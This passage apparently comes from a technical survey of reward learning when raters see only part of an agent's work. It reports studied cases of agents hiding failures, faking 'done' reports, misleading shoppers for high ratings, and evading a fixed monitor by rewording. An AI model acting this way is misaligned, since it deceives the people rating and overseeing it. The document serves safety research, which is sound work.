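In the cases so far, agents hid things because doing so raised their ratings. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant without that motive would ever hide things. They study assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward but only the person knows what the reward is. In their version, each may also see things that the other cannot. The reward depends on what actually happens, so the assistant gains nothing by merely looking good.

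By the paper's definition, one signal is less informative than another if someone who did not know the state could produce it from the other signal, but not the reverse. For example, deleting the errors from a full log makes it less informative, because nobody can restore them from the shortened log alone. An action interferes with observations if the assistant could have given the person a more informative signal by taking another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward.

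An assistant never needs to interfere if the person knows everything it knows. In one example, CUDA installs successfully half the time and logging is off by default. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person should do nothing and get 0. With a log, they can run the experiment only when the installation has succeeded and get 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its own failures, whereas the earlier agent learned to suppress them because it was trained on ratings.

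An assistant with private knowledge, however, may do best by interfering with what the user sees. Suppose a user lists the available versions of CUDA, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the user's other software. If it can't send a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that whatever the user picks will work. Each removal counts as interference because it makes the list less informative about what is available. But a user who knows how the assistant filters the list can learn from it which versions are compatible, which they couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, based on what a person who knows the policy could infer. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the assistant and one for the person, that avoids interference in this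 second sense.

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. In another example, a user chooses between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one of them look as if it has a graphics processor, and the user's choice reveals which type they prefer. The assistant later has to choose between the two types for the user, with ten times as much at stake.

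The third reason comes from the Boltzmann-rational model. For example, a person must choose between two command options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A person who reads a short summary learns only which option is better, so they compare its expected value of 4 with 0 and, at β = 1, get 3.93 on average. A person who reads the full manual also learns the exact value. They almost always choose correctly when the better option is worth 7 but choose wrongly 27% of the time when it is worth 1, so their average falls to 3.86. The manual is better for people who choose almost at random. The summary's advantage depends on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, even if they have been told the right answer.

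Communication removes some of these incentives. If the assistant can send the person unlimited messages, it can report which versions are compatible and leave the list alone. Removing the need for disguised computers also requires that the person can tell the assistant what they prefer. Emmons and colleagues caution that their theorems assume messages take no time or effort and that the recipient can understand and act on them, whereas real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. Communication does not help with the third reason, since in that case neither side knows anything the other doesn't.

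The paper's experiment measures the trade-off in a simulated shopping game. Each of five products has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the person chooses from the rest by the first quality alone, with Boltzmann errors. Over 30,000 simulated trials per setting, when the assistant had no private information, hiding products only did harm. Hiding became more useful as the assistant knew more.

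When the assistant sees the second quality of two products, the extreme cases can be worked out by hand. A person who chooses at random gets 1.00 on average if the assistant hides nothing and 1.21 if it hides four products, which amounts to making the choice for them. A person who never errs gets 1.33 if the assistant hides nothing, 1.35 if it hides one product and 1.21 if it hides four. So the best amount of hiding for a competent person is small and gains very little. The simulated person never reasons about why a product is missing, and the experiment involved no real people.

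### Losing information without deceiving

An omission alone does not show that an agent is deceptive. Every summary leaves something out, and a developer who penalised all omissions would push agents towards reports as long as the work itself. Deceptive inflation also requires raters to overrate the agent's work, and removing incompatible versions from a list does not necessarily make them do so. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they withhold something and let them override that choice.

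This behavior is called interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy keeps calibrated beliefs, so hidden information makes them less certain but doesn't mislead them. But few raters know the policy. A user unaware of the filter will wrongly think the missing versions are unavailable, though this does no harm here. A rater who still gives "done" a 90% chance of being true when only 20% of such reports are genuine also has a false belief, and it leads to a loss of 21 points per report.

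An agent can also deceive without removing any information. Suppose it writes "no change" whenever it has fixed the bug and "done" whenever it has left the code alone. A rater who believes the reports will be wrong about every run. But someone who knows how the agent reports can work out what happened each time, so the agent does not interfere with observations under the policy-level definition.

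## Modelling beliefs about features instead of whole trajectories

The belief matrix becomes enormous once an agent can choose its own actions and write its own reports. An agent that takes 50 steps, with ten options at each, has 10⁵⁰ possible trajectories, and the matrix must contain a probability for each one after every observation. No rater holds such probabilities. Someone who reads a report on a new login page may think the page works and there is some chance of a security hole, but they don't divide that chance among all the runs that could have left one.

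Lang and Forré therefore replace beliefs about trajectories with beliefs about features. A feature is a property of a trajectory that the rater might care about, such as "contains a vulnerability". If the return is a weighted sum of features, this replacement doesn't change the expected return, because averaging the return over the trajectories the rater imagines gives the same result as averaging each feature and then applying the weights. Two raters who picture very different trajectories will give the same rating if they have the same values and expect the same features on average.

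### The four parts of the model

The model consists of

- the features, a list of n properties that a run can have
- the true strengths, λ(s), which are n numbers for how strongly each feature is present in trajectory s
- the believed strengths, ε(o), which are n numbers for how strongly the rater thinks each feature is present after seeing observation o
- the allowed reward weights, V, which is the set of all lists of weights w that the rater might have, where each weight is the value of one unit of a feature

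The true return and the rating are then

G(s) = λ(s) · w

rating(o) = ε(o) · w

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Let a working login page be worth 10 and a vulnerability −30. A page that works but has a vulnerability has true strengths (1, 1) and a return of −20. A rater who is sure that the page works and sees a 20% chance of a vulnerability has believed strengths (1, 0.2) and rates it 10 − 6 = 4.

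The believed strengths don't have to come from a consistent set of probabilities, so the model also allows for raters who are confused or always underestimate a feature. The earlier model is the special case in which every trajectory is its own feature. In that case, ε(o) is a row of the belief matrix, and V contains the return functions that some reward function can produce.

### When the ambiguity vanishes

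Suppose the rater's weights are w and the learner finds other allowed weights, w̃, that predict every rating correctly. Their difference, w′ = w̃ − w, satisfies

ε(o) · w′ = 0 for every observation o

The learner's return for trajectory s is then wrong by λ(s) · w′. If V is closed under addition and scaling, as the theory assumes, w′ is also in V. The ambiguity is the set of all such errors. It generalises the overlap of ker B and im Γ in the trajectory-level theorem by Lang and colleagues.

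Lang and Forré call a model complete if this ambiguity contains only zero. When all weights are allowed, the rule from the NumPy task applies with features in place of steps, so the model is complete exactly when, for every s, the true strengths λ(s) are a weighted sum of believed strengths ε(o).

If λ(s) = a₁ε(o₁) + a₂ε(o₂) + …, then λ(s) · w′ is a sum of zeros, so the return of s has no error. That return is a₁ times the first rating plus a₂ times the second, and so on. Conversely, suppose some λ(s) is not a weighted sum of the ε(o). Then some change to the weights is at right angles to every ε(o) but not to λ(s). This change alters the return of s without altering any rating, so the model is not complete.

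The number of trajectories no longer matters. With n features, n suitable observations are enough, and fewer may be enough if V rules out some weights. The rater's beliefs can be badly wrong, provided that the learner knows them and they vary enough.

Completeness also doesn't require the learner to find every weight. If every possible crash also loses the user's data, and the rater knows this, the learner can't tell from the ratings how much of the harm comes from the crash and how much from the data loss. But no trajectory has one without the other, so only the total harm affects any return.

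### Four stories and an unnoticed vulnerability

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4, and the learner infers weights of −2, 2, 1 and −1 for four features. The features and strengths in this table are invented to fit those numbers.

| Story | Scary | Funny | Animals | Sad | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
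| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Stories A and B differ only in that one is scary and the other funny, so "funny" is worth 4 more than "scary". Story C shows that their values add up to 0, so "funny" is worth 2 and "scary" −2. Story A then implies that "sad" is worth −1, and story D that each unit of "animals" is worth 1.

The learner can now score any story, including one that the child misunderstood. If the child falls asleep before the sad ending of a funny story, they will rate it 2, but the learner will score it 2 − 1 = 1.

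This works because the child gives each story a number. Lang and Forré also consider raters who only choose between options, which reveals only differences in value. Adding −1.5, 2.5, 1.25 and −0.5 to the weights would raise the apparent value of all four stories by 1, so the new weights would fit every choice equally well. A fifth story with none of these features would rule them out, because its value would stay at 0 while the others rose. In general, when raters only make choices, the differences between the observations' believed strengths must span the differences between the trajectories' true strengths.

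The other example concerns code with a vulnerability that the rater never notices. With the values from the login page, the ratings are as follows:

| Program | True strengths (works, vulnerable) | Believed strengths | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vulnerability | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 10 |
| Unnoticed vulnerability | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 10 |
| Noticed vulnerability | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −20 |

Without the last row, the learner finds that working code is worth 10 but learns nothing about vulnerabilities. A vulnerability weight of −30, 0 or 50 would fit equally well. Many fitting methods are biased towards small weights and would set this one to 0, so an agent trained on the result would not be penalised for vulnerabilities.

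The last row shows that the rating falls by 30 when the rater notices the vulnerability, so the vulnerability's weight is −30. The learner then gives the program with the unnoticed vulnerability −20, although the rater gave it 10.

A naive learner that used the same two features would get the vulnerability weight wrong even if the data included noticed vulnerabilities. If raters miss nine vulnerabilities for each one they notice, vulnerable programs have an average rating of (9 × 10 − 20) / 10 = 7. Clean programs are rated 10, so the naive learner sets the weight at −3. More ratings in the same proportion would not change this. The belief-aware learner sets the weight at −30 whatever the proportion, because it does not count the missed cases as evidence that vulnerabilities are harmless.

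As before, a mere suspicion would be enough too, though a weak one magnifies any error in the rating.

### Using a richer model in place of the true one

In both examples the learner knows which features the rater thinks about and what the rater believes about them. A real developer knows neither, but Lang and Forré prove that another model can sometimes replace the true one. The substitute covers the true model if, for any weights the rater might have, a single set of allowed weights in the substitute produces both the same returns and the same ratings. If the substitute is also complete, the learner can use it to recover the true returns.

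To see why, let ŵ be the weights in the substitute that reproduce the rater's ratings and the true returns. The learner isn't given ŵ and may find different weights that fit the ratings. Both sets of weights predict the same ratings, so, because the substitute is complete, they must also predict the same returns, which are the true ones. The learner therefore doesn't need to identify which features the rater had in mind.

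Suppose the rater thinks only in terms of "vulnerability", while the substitute has separate features for exposed passwords and for flaws that let attackers run their own commands. The substitute covers the true model, because a weight of −30 on each feature expresses the same values. But it may not be complete. If the rater notices only exposed passwords, the ratings don't determine the weight on the other feature, although they would determine the single weight in the simpler model. Adding features makes a substitute more likely to cover the true model and less likely to be complete.

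A substitute model can fit the ratings perfectly without covering the true model. Naive learning amounts to using a substitute with one feature per observation, where each trajectory has the feature of the observation it produces. This model is complete and can fit any set of ratings, but it gives the same return to all trajectories that produce the same observation, so it cannot express true returns that differ between them.

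A poor fit is more informative. If the substitute gave the noticed and unnoticed vulnerabilities the same believed strengths, no weights could explain ratings of both −20 and 10, and the developer would know that something was wrong.

Lang and Forré also consider symmetry, which can reduce what the developer needs to know. Suppose a robot can break vases anywhere in a room, but the rater sees only the left half and never suspects damage on the right. A model with a separate weight for each side is incomplete, because no rating depends on the weight for the right. If the rater minds both kinds of breakage equally, the developer can use a single weight, which ratings of what happens on the left determine. The developer then needs to know only which differences don't matter to the rater. If the vases on the right are heirlooms, the assumption of equal concern is false, and the developer can't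 detect the mistake from these ratings.

### Reading the features from a language model

To find a substitute with enough features, Lang and Forré turn to the internal representations of a language model. As the model processes a text, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher trains to predict something, such as whether a sentence is true. Here the probe predicts ratings:

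1. The developer gives the model what the rater saw and records the activations, which serve as the believed strengths.
2. The developer trains a linear probe to predict the rater's ratings from these activations. The probe's weights serve as the reward weights.
3. The developer gives the model the full trajectory and records the activations again. These serve as the true strengths.
4. The developer applies the same probe to the new activations and uses its output as the return.

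In the vulnerability example, the probe would learn to associate activations representing a vulnerability with low ratings, based on the cases where raters noticed one. When the model later reads the full log of another run and detects a vulnerability that the report concealed, the same activations would lower the score.

The proposal works much like ordinary RLHF, except that it gives the reward model the rater's view while the model learns the weights and the full view when the model applies them. Ordinary RLHF gives the model the same kind of input at both stages, which results in naive learning if that input contains facts the rater missed. The developer should leave the rest of the network unchanged while training the probe. Otherwise, the network could learn new features that explain the ratings but mean something else in a full trajectory.

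An earlier workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, proposed adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula to account for what annotators know and how well they judge. This can keep a learner from trusting a poorly informed answer too much. But to score what the annotator missed, the learner also needs information about it. In Lang and Forré's proposal, that information comes from the model's reading of the full trajectory.

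Lang and Forré's work is theoretical and contains no experiment with the probe. Lang included it as a chapter in a doctoral thesis, *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning*, and described it there as giving theoretical conditions and an outline of the practice. No test of the full method appears to have been published since then. The human studies by Shaheen and colleagues and by Dandekar and colleagues support the method's starting point, that beliefs affect feedback, but neither study used a model's activations to correct for those beliefs.

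A test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could choose tasks with checkable outcomes, have people rate only the reports, and see whether the probe's scores for the full runs match the outcomes better than a naive reward model's scores do. Until someone does this, the case for the method depends on whether its premises hold.

### Are the features linear?

The method requires two kinds of linearity. The rater's values must be a weighted sum of features, and the model's activations must represent those features in proportion to their strength.

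When features interact, values may not be a weighted sum of them. If a vulnerability does harm only in code that goes into use, the model needs a feature for the combination as well as for "vulnerable" and "in use". The rater's beliefs about the two features don't determine their belief about the combination. Someone who gives each a 50% chance may think they always occur together or never do. A language model might well represent many such combinations, which is a reason to prefer its features to a short handwritten list.

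There is some evidence against the assumption about activations. The forum post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* examines how a model represents the mean and variance of the numbers it has been reading. These representations lie on a curved surface, and a linear probe trained at one point on the surface transfers only to nearby points. That task is far simpler than judging an agent's work, but the probe for ratings would have to transfer to a distant point, from a rater's doubts about a report to near certainty about a full log.

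Curvature could make the probe underestimate the penalty for a vulnerability. Suppose the activation is 0.4 when the model thinks a vulnerability is 20% likely and 1 when it is certain. If the rating falls by 6 at an activation of 0.4, the probe's weight is −15. When the model is certain, the probe then subtracts 15 instead of 30. The sign is still right, but an agent might accept vulnerabilities that the rater would consider far too serious to accept.

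Reports and full logs also differ in ways that have nothing to do with value, such as length and format, and some activations will respond to these differences. If those activations never vary among the reports, the ratings don't determine their weights, just as they didn't determine the weight of the unnoticed vulnerability. A preference for small weights would help here, since the correct weight for length may well be 0, but it would also set the weight of an unnoticed vulnerability to 0.

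Even an accurate probe can fail once an agent trains against it. Another chapter of Lang's thesis proves that a reward model with a low error on its training data can still produce a policy far worse than the best one, because optimisation changes which trajectories occur. The completeness theorem avoids this problem by assuming an exact fit and a model that covers every possible trajectory, neither of which is guaranteed for a trained probe.

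### Does the model share the rater's blind spots?

The model must expect what the rater expected when it is given the rater's view, and detect what the rater missed when it is given the full trajectory. Hiding the log from the model may be enough when the rater's only handicap is not having seen it, but not when the rater sees the code and doesn't understand it, because a capable model would find the vulnerability in the same code. The probe would then learn from a rating of 10 that vulnerabilities are harmless.

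Even hiding information from a model may not give it the expectations a human rater would have. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) tests models that judge a robot's progress from camera images. Hiding the decisive view made nearly every model less accurate. RynnValue-4B, for example, fell from 0.572 to 0.450 on Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each type of answer equally. When no camera showed the task, most of the models that judged pairs of inputs still reported progress, and none of the tested interfaces let a model answer that it had too little evidence. A human rater might have been much more doubtful. However, the study measured the models' answers, not their activations, which may contain doubt that doesn't appear in the answers.

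The developer could instead describe the rater in a prompt and have the model consider what that person would believe. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025) partly supports this. It found that language models have structured internal representations of other people's beliefs, which improve with model size and fine-tuning but change too easily with the wording of the prompt. Targeted edits to the activations could correct some wrong inferences about others' beliefs, though a developer would need to know the rater's actual belief to make the right edit.

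Another option is to fine-tune the model to hold the rater's beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents to instil a belief about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but this did not prevent the broader misalignment that can follow when a model learns to hack rewards. A model might likewise learn to state a rater's opinions while the activations that the probe reads stay much the same. The paper's tests would be useful here because, besides the model's direct answers, they check whether the belief affects related tasks, survives challenges and changes how the model judges examples of its own behaviour.

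*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes conditions for calling such a representation a belief, and notes that the field has no unified theoretical foundation. The probe requires only activations that vary with the rater's expectations, whether or not the model itself believes anything.

Whatever the approach, a developer would want to check the model's predictions against real people, but researchers have done little of this. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) reviews work on predicting how people respond to AI systems. One of its three conditions for a proper test is that the forecast of a person's response should depend on what the system proposes to do. None of the experiments in the 25 language-model papers it examined met all three. There is therefore little evidence that a model can predict what a rater will think after reading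 a particular report. The developer could avoid simulating the rater by asking the model what it knows about the run, but would then have to trust its answer.

### Does someone notice every serious fault?

Completeness requires every feature that matters to show up somewhere in the raters' beliefs. Raters can miss most vulnerabilities, as long as they suspect some and the model represents the missed ones with the same feature. Suppose raters notice careless mistakes but never notice deliberate back doors. If the model has a separate feature for each, the ratings don't determine the weight for back doors. If it has one feature for both, a back door gets the same −30 as a careless mistake, even if the rater would consider it ten times worse.

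Faults that raters rarely notice are also hard to learn about from ordinary comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because an important difference is hidden. In both cases raters split nearly evenly, and a standard reward model concludes that the options are about equally good. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice as

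η + β · Δ

where Δ is the true difference in value, β is the rater's attention to that comparison, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring a familiar format. Choices alone cannot separate the three. Even with no default tendency, they reveal only the product of attention and value, much as the ratings of "done" and "should be fixed" revealed only the product of a difference in belief and a difference in value.

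Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if most raters get each comparison right. If A is truly better than B, and B better than C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see than the others, raters might prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 52.5% and B to C 62.2%. With equal numbers of each comparison, the standard formula ranks B first, because B wins more of its comparisons than A does.

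Xing also shows that the number of comparisons needed to tell which option is better grows as 1/β². If attention falls to a tenth, the learner needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. A fault that raters notice only occasionally may therefore satisfy the completeness condition and still require more data than anyone will collect.

In comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two language models' answers, Xing found more circular preferences than chance would produce. No single score per model can represent such preferences. They fit the theory of uneven attention, but they could also arise because people want different things from an answer.

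In a separate set of perceptual comparisons, researchers recorded response times and eye movements. The speed of a choice helped indicate the size of the difference between the options, which the choice alone did not show. Similar records might help a developer distinguish a rater who found two reports equally good from one who never looked at the part that mattered. They would not help with a fault that did not show up in either report.

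## Changing what the rater sees

The methods so far are attempts to reason about the parts of each run that the rater doesn't see. A developer can also show the rater more. For example, after a run that ends in "done", someone could check the code to see whether the fix is genuine, and tell the rater before the rater judges the run.

### What one inspected run adds

In the formalism, an inspected run is a new observation with its own row in the belief matrix B. A rater who has seen that a fix is fake no longer has to guess, so the row puts all its weight on one trajectory:

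| Observation | Genuine fix | Faked fix | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "done" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "no change" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "done", and inspection finds a fake | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The apparent value of the new observation is the return of a faked fix. At β = 0.1, a rater who compares the inspected fake with a run known to have changed nothing prefers the second run 88.1% of the time. The learner inverts the logistic formula and gets a difference of 20, so a faked fix is worth −20. If the learner also knows that the rater gives an uninspected "done" a 90% chance of being genuine, it can use the old rating of 7 to calculate that a genuine fix is worth (7 + 2) / 0.9 = 10.

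The learner can also do without that belief. If raters also judge an inspected genuine fix, the learner can infer its value of 10 directly from their choices, then work out how much they trust an uninspected "done", as in the practice tasks described earlier. Inspection would also distinguish the two earlier raters who gave identical ratings even though one wanted fakes. When shown a fake, that rater would value it at 10 and the other at −20.

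The ambiguity theorem generalizes this. The apparent value of an inspected trajectory is its return, so any change to the reward that leaves the ratings the same also leaves that return the same, up to an overall constant. If raters inspect every possible trajectory at some point, the ambiguity contains only zero, whatever they believe about uninspected runs.

### How few inspections are enough

With unlimited data, a developer could inspect a random 1% of runs and still see every kind of run the agent produces as often as the learner needs. The developer should pair inspected runs with each other or with runs that hide nothing. If each run were instead selected for inspection independently, only one pair in 10,000 would contain two inspected runs.

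The learner also needs a record of which runs the rater inspected. Suppose the rater inspected 1% of the faked fixes, and a naive learner pools all comparisons between faked fixes and "no change". The rater prefers the fake 66.8% of the time without inspection and 11.9% of the time with it, or 66.3% overall. The naive learner therefore estimates the value of a faked fix at about 6.8. It would keep ranking fakes above an honest "no change" until raters inspected about 31% of them. A learner that treats the inspected comparisons separately estimates the value at −20, whatever the rate of inspection. It can apply that value to uninspected runs too, if its reward model can identify a fake from its trajectory.

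Real data are limited, and precise estimates can require many runs. Estimating the −20 with a standard error of 2 takes about 240 comparisons between an inspected fake and a run that changed nothing. At a 1% inspection rate, that requires 24,000 runs with fakes in them, or 24 million runs in total if only one in 1,000 contains the fault. Serious faults are harder to measure because raters reject them almost every time, and the learner infers their size from the few times raters don't. A fault worth −60 would need about 10,000 comparisons for the same precision, though far fewer would show that it is very bad.

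Each inspection can also be expensive. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests agents that operate computers, in runs with hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. It gives the high cost of human evaluation as the reason many projects use language models as judges.

The argument doesn't require random selection, so a developer can save money by inspecting suspicious runs or planting faults for raters to judge. But planted faults include only the kinds someone has thought of, and they may differ from the faults an agent makes itself. Mohammadi injected six types of fault into the simulated support desk described earlier, then let a language model run the desk for 60 episodes. Automatic checks, which could detect four of the six types, found 13 faulty episodes, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early.

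Finally, the argument assumes that raters understand the runs they inspect. Suppose they mistake 30% of inspected fakes for genuine fixes. They would then prefer the fake to "no change" in 30.3% of comparisons instead of 11.9%, and the learner would estimate the fake's value at −8.3. More inspections of the same quality would not correct this.

### Final messages compared with full records

Mohammadi also provides the most direct test of what full records add. The test set contained 100 correct runs and 300 with a single injected fault, and the judge was a language model with 14 billion parameters. Its score was its flag rate on faulty runs minus its flag rate on the correct runs they came from. For the 200 faults that left the final reply unchanged, a judge given only the request and the reply necessarily scored zero, because its input was the same for the faulty and correct runs. When the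 same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones, for a score of 1.00.

A second experiment separated the effect of the record from the effect of the instructions. A judge that saw every step but was told to judge only the reply scored 0.69 on the same faults. It caught every refund the agent issued without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of 50 cases where the agent used the wrong tool. Raters may therefore need instructions on what to look for as well as the record.

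Even the careful judge did poorly when the fault was in the reply. Mohammadi had added an invented promise to the reply in 50 runs, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge flagged 9 of them, and 8 of those contained the same sentence about a voucher. In the runs it missed, the judge checked the steps, found them in order and accepted the false claim.

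*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that judges struggle more with faults that agents produce themselves. The data included 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, and a database showed whether each task had succeeded. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were given whole conversations and asked to separate true successes from false claims of success. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, none scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even one that included the full task specification. Removing the agent's closing message raised the best score only from 0.58 to 0.64.

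The judges seemed to take confident language as evidence of success. They were also more likely to recognise a failed task when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success. Training on such judgments would favour false claims over honest admissions, even though the judges had the record. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on new tasks, so the text contained usable information.

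The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The faults in Mohammadi's study broke a written procedure in runs of about six steps, whereas the judges in Advani's study had to work out whether a longer conversation had achieved its goal. Mohammadi's judge with the full record caught only 6 of the 13 episodes in which the agent stopped early on its own. Both studies used language models as judges, so they don't show how well people would do with the same records.

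A further difficulty is that agents adapt to whoever reads the record. In a training experiment by Li and colleagues, agents answered questions with a search tool but could also use a forbidden source that contained the answers. Before training they hardly used it, but after training on outcomes alone they used it for nearly every question. A fixed monitor that read the full record and penalised violations reduced this at first, but agents then found wording that got past it. Li and colleagues therefore trained the monitor alongside the agent and used a separate fixed model to check the violations the monitor reported. Use of the forbidden source fell to about zero, and the agents answered more questions correctly by permitted means than they had before training.

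In the belief matrix, a fixed monitor's row for an inspected violation starts with most of its weight on the violation. That weight falls as the agent learns to make its record look innocent, so inspection can become less informative during training even if the inspection rate stays the same.

### Rating after the outcome

Sometimes the rater needs to wait rather than read more. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, customers rated the chatbot highly because they did not yet know what they had bought. The researchers' main proposal, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), delays the rating. The customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and then the customer rates the conversation.

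Liang and colleagues tested partial hindsight, in which the rater learns a limited amount about the outcome, such as whether the television they bought has the resolution they wanted, and oracle hindsight, in which the rater gets all the outcome information. The difference matters for identifying the true return because, in this experiment, the value of a suitable product depended on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. A buyer who learns only that the television is suitable may still not know whether they overpaid.

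The theoretical argument compares two ways to value a conversation. The foresight value averages over what the customer believes after talking to the chatbot, so a chatbot can raise it by making the customer too optimistic. The hindsight value averages over outcomes from a model of the world. This model can run without the chatbot's claims as input, in which case false promises don't affect the simulated product.

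Liang and colleagues also prove a bound for raters who see the next N steps of consequences. Such a rater prefers one run to another with a probability in the range

σ(β · (ΔR ± γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)))

Here σ is the logistic curve, ΔR is the true difference in return, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. The second term is the most that later consequences could contribute. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. The bound applies only to consequences the rater sees, so waiting longer doesn't help if a vulnerability does its damage in a part of the system that nobody looks at.

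For the main experiment, Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model, on 10,000 simulated comparisons. They trained it with DPO and with PPO, which uses a separate reward model. Satisfaction is on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True value of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
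| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Partial hindsight lowered satisfaction but turned an average loss into a gain. The same pattern appeared when Llama-3-8B gave advice on restaurants and online courses. Training also changed how the shopping chatbots performed on other tasks. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

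In the study described earlier, the other half of the 200 people used a chatbot trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true value of purchases | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

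The two chatbots made almost equally good first impressions, and the difference between them was clear only from the outcomes. People's first ratings also correlated with how well they had done, but only for the hindsight-trained chatbot. The study used only ten shopping scenarios with prepared answers, so it is good evidence about this kind of advice but provides little evidence about longer tasks.

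### If the simulated outcome is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can be inaccurate without giving the chatbot a reason to lie, as long as the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. They tested this by using the chatbot's own model as the simulator in place of a much larger one with 70 billion parameters. With PPO, the true value of purchases fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

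Random errors of this kind shrink the differences the learner infers, as misread inspections do, but they usually leave the ranking intact. An error that always favours the same kind of action is worse. If the simulator shares the rater's blind spot and never predicts that anyone will exploit a vulnerability, insecure code will look as good in hindsight as secure code. The agent can then benefit from writing insecure code when that is quicker, without having to deceive the simulator.

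Independence is also harder to achieve when the agent does the work itself. A simulator can predict how a television will perform from a list of its features, without reading the sales conversation. But to predict how a program will behave, it has to read the program, which the agent wrote and may have filled with reassuring comments. Running the program, where possible, would be better because it would produce a real outcome instead of a predicted one.

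### Many cheap ratings or a few costly ones

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between rating many reports and inspecting a few runs. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied a similar choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using questions with two possible answers. They trained Llama-3 8B first on labels from a much weaker model and then on correct labels. A correct label cost 1 imaginary dollar, and a label from the weaker model cost 10 cents.

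| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose attribute the pattern to pretraining, which has already taught the model much of what it needs to answer the questions. Weak labels are accurate enough to show the model what the task is, and after that, any further money is better spent on correct labels. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a broad knowledge test after ten examples.

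The weak model's labels contained mistakes but were still informative about the correct answer, whereas ratings of reports that read "done" do not distinguish genuine fixes from faked ones.

Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, analyse a case closer to this one. A costly label scores an answer on K separate criteria, such as factuality and safety, and a cheap label gives only a weighted average of the scores. The learner wants to predict all K. An apparent value has the same form, with returns in place of scores and beliefs in place of weights. The usefulness of cheap labels depends on the ratio

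λ = (cost of costly label × its noise × sum of squared weights) / (cost of cheap label × its noise)

where noise means the variance of the error. If the learner knows the weights, cheap labels are worth buying only when λ is greater than K. With five equally weighted criteria and equal noise, the sum of squared weights is 0.2, so the cheap label must cost less than a twenty-fifth of the costly one. Even if cheap labels were free and perfectly accurate, they would reduce the prediction error for a given budget by less than 1/K, here 20%. The other four-fifths of the error concerns differences between criteria that the average does not reveal.

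Cheap labels are less useful when the weights are unknown. If each answer has d measured features, the threshold rises from K to dK / (d − K + 1). With ten features and five criteria, the cheap label must now cost less than about one forty-second of the costly one, and the limit on the gain falls to 12%. These figures show how much is lost by not knowing the rater's beliefs in a setting simple enough to calculate it. However, the model is linear and uses the same weights for every answer, whereas a rater's beliefs vary from report to report.

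Other recent work tries to identify which weak labels can be trusted. *Trust Functions* (2026) trained a filter to predict when a weak teacher is right. In strategy games, training on the labels that passed the filter beat training on the same number of correct labels in 8 of 12 comparisons. A filter like this could learn that raters judge "no change" well and "done" badly, but it would discard the ratings of "done" without replacing them. For medical imaging, *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) estimates how many correct labels a developer can have before adding weak ones does harm.

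### Asking the model what happened

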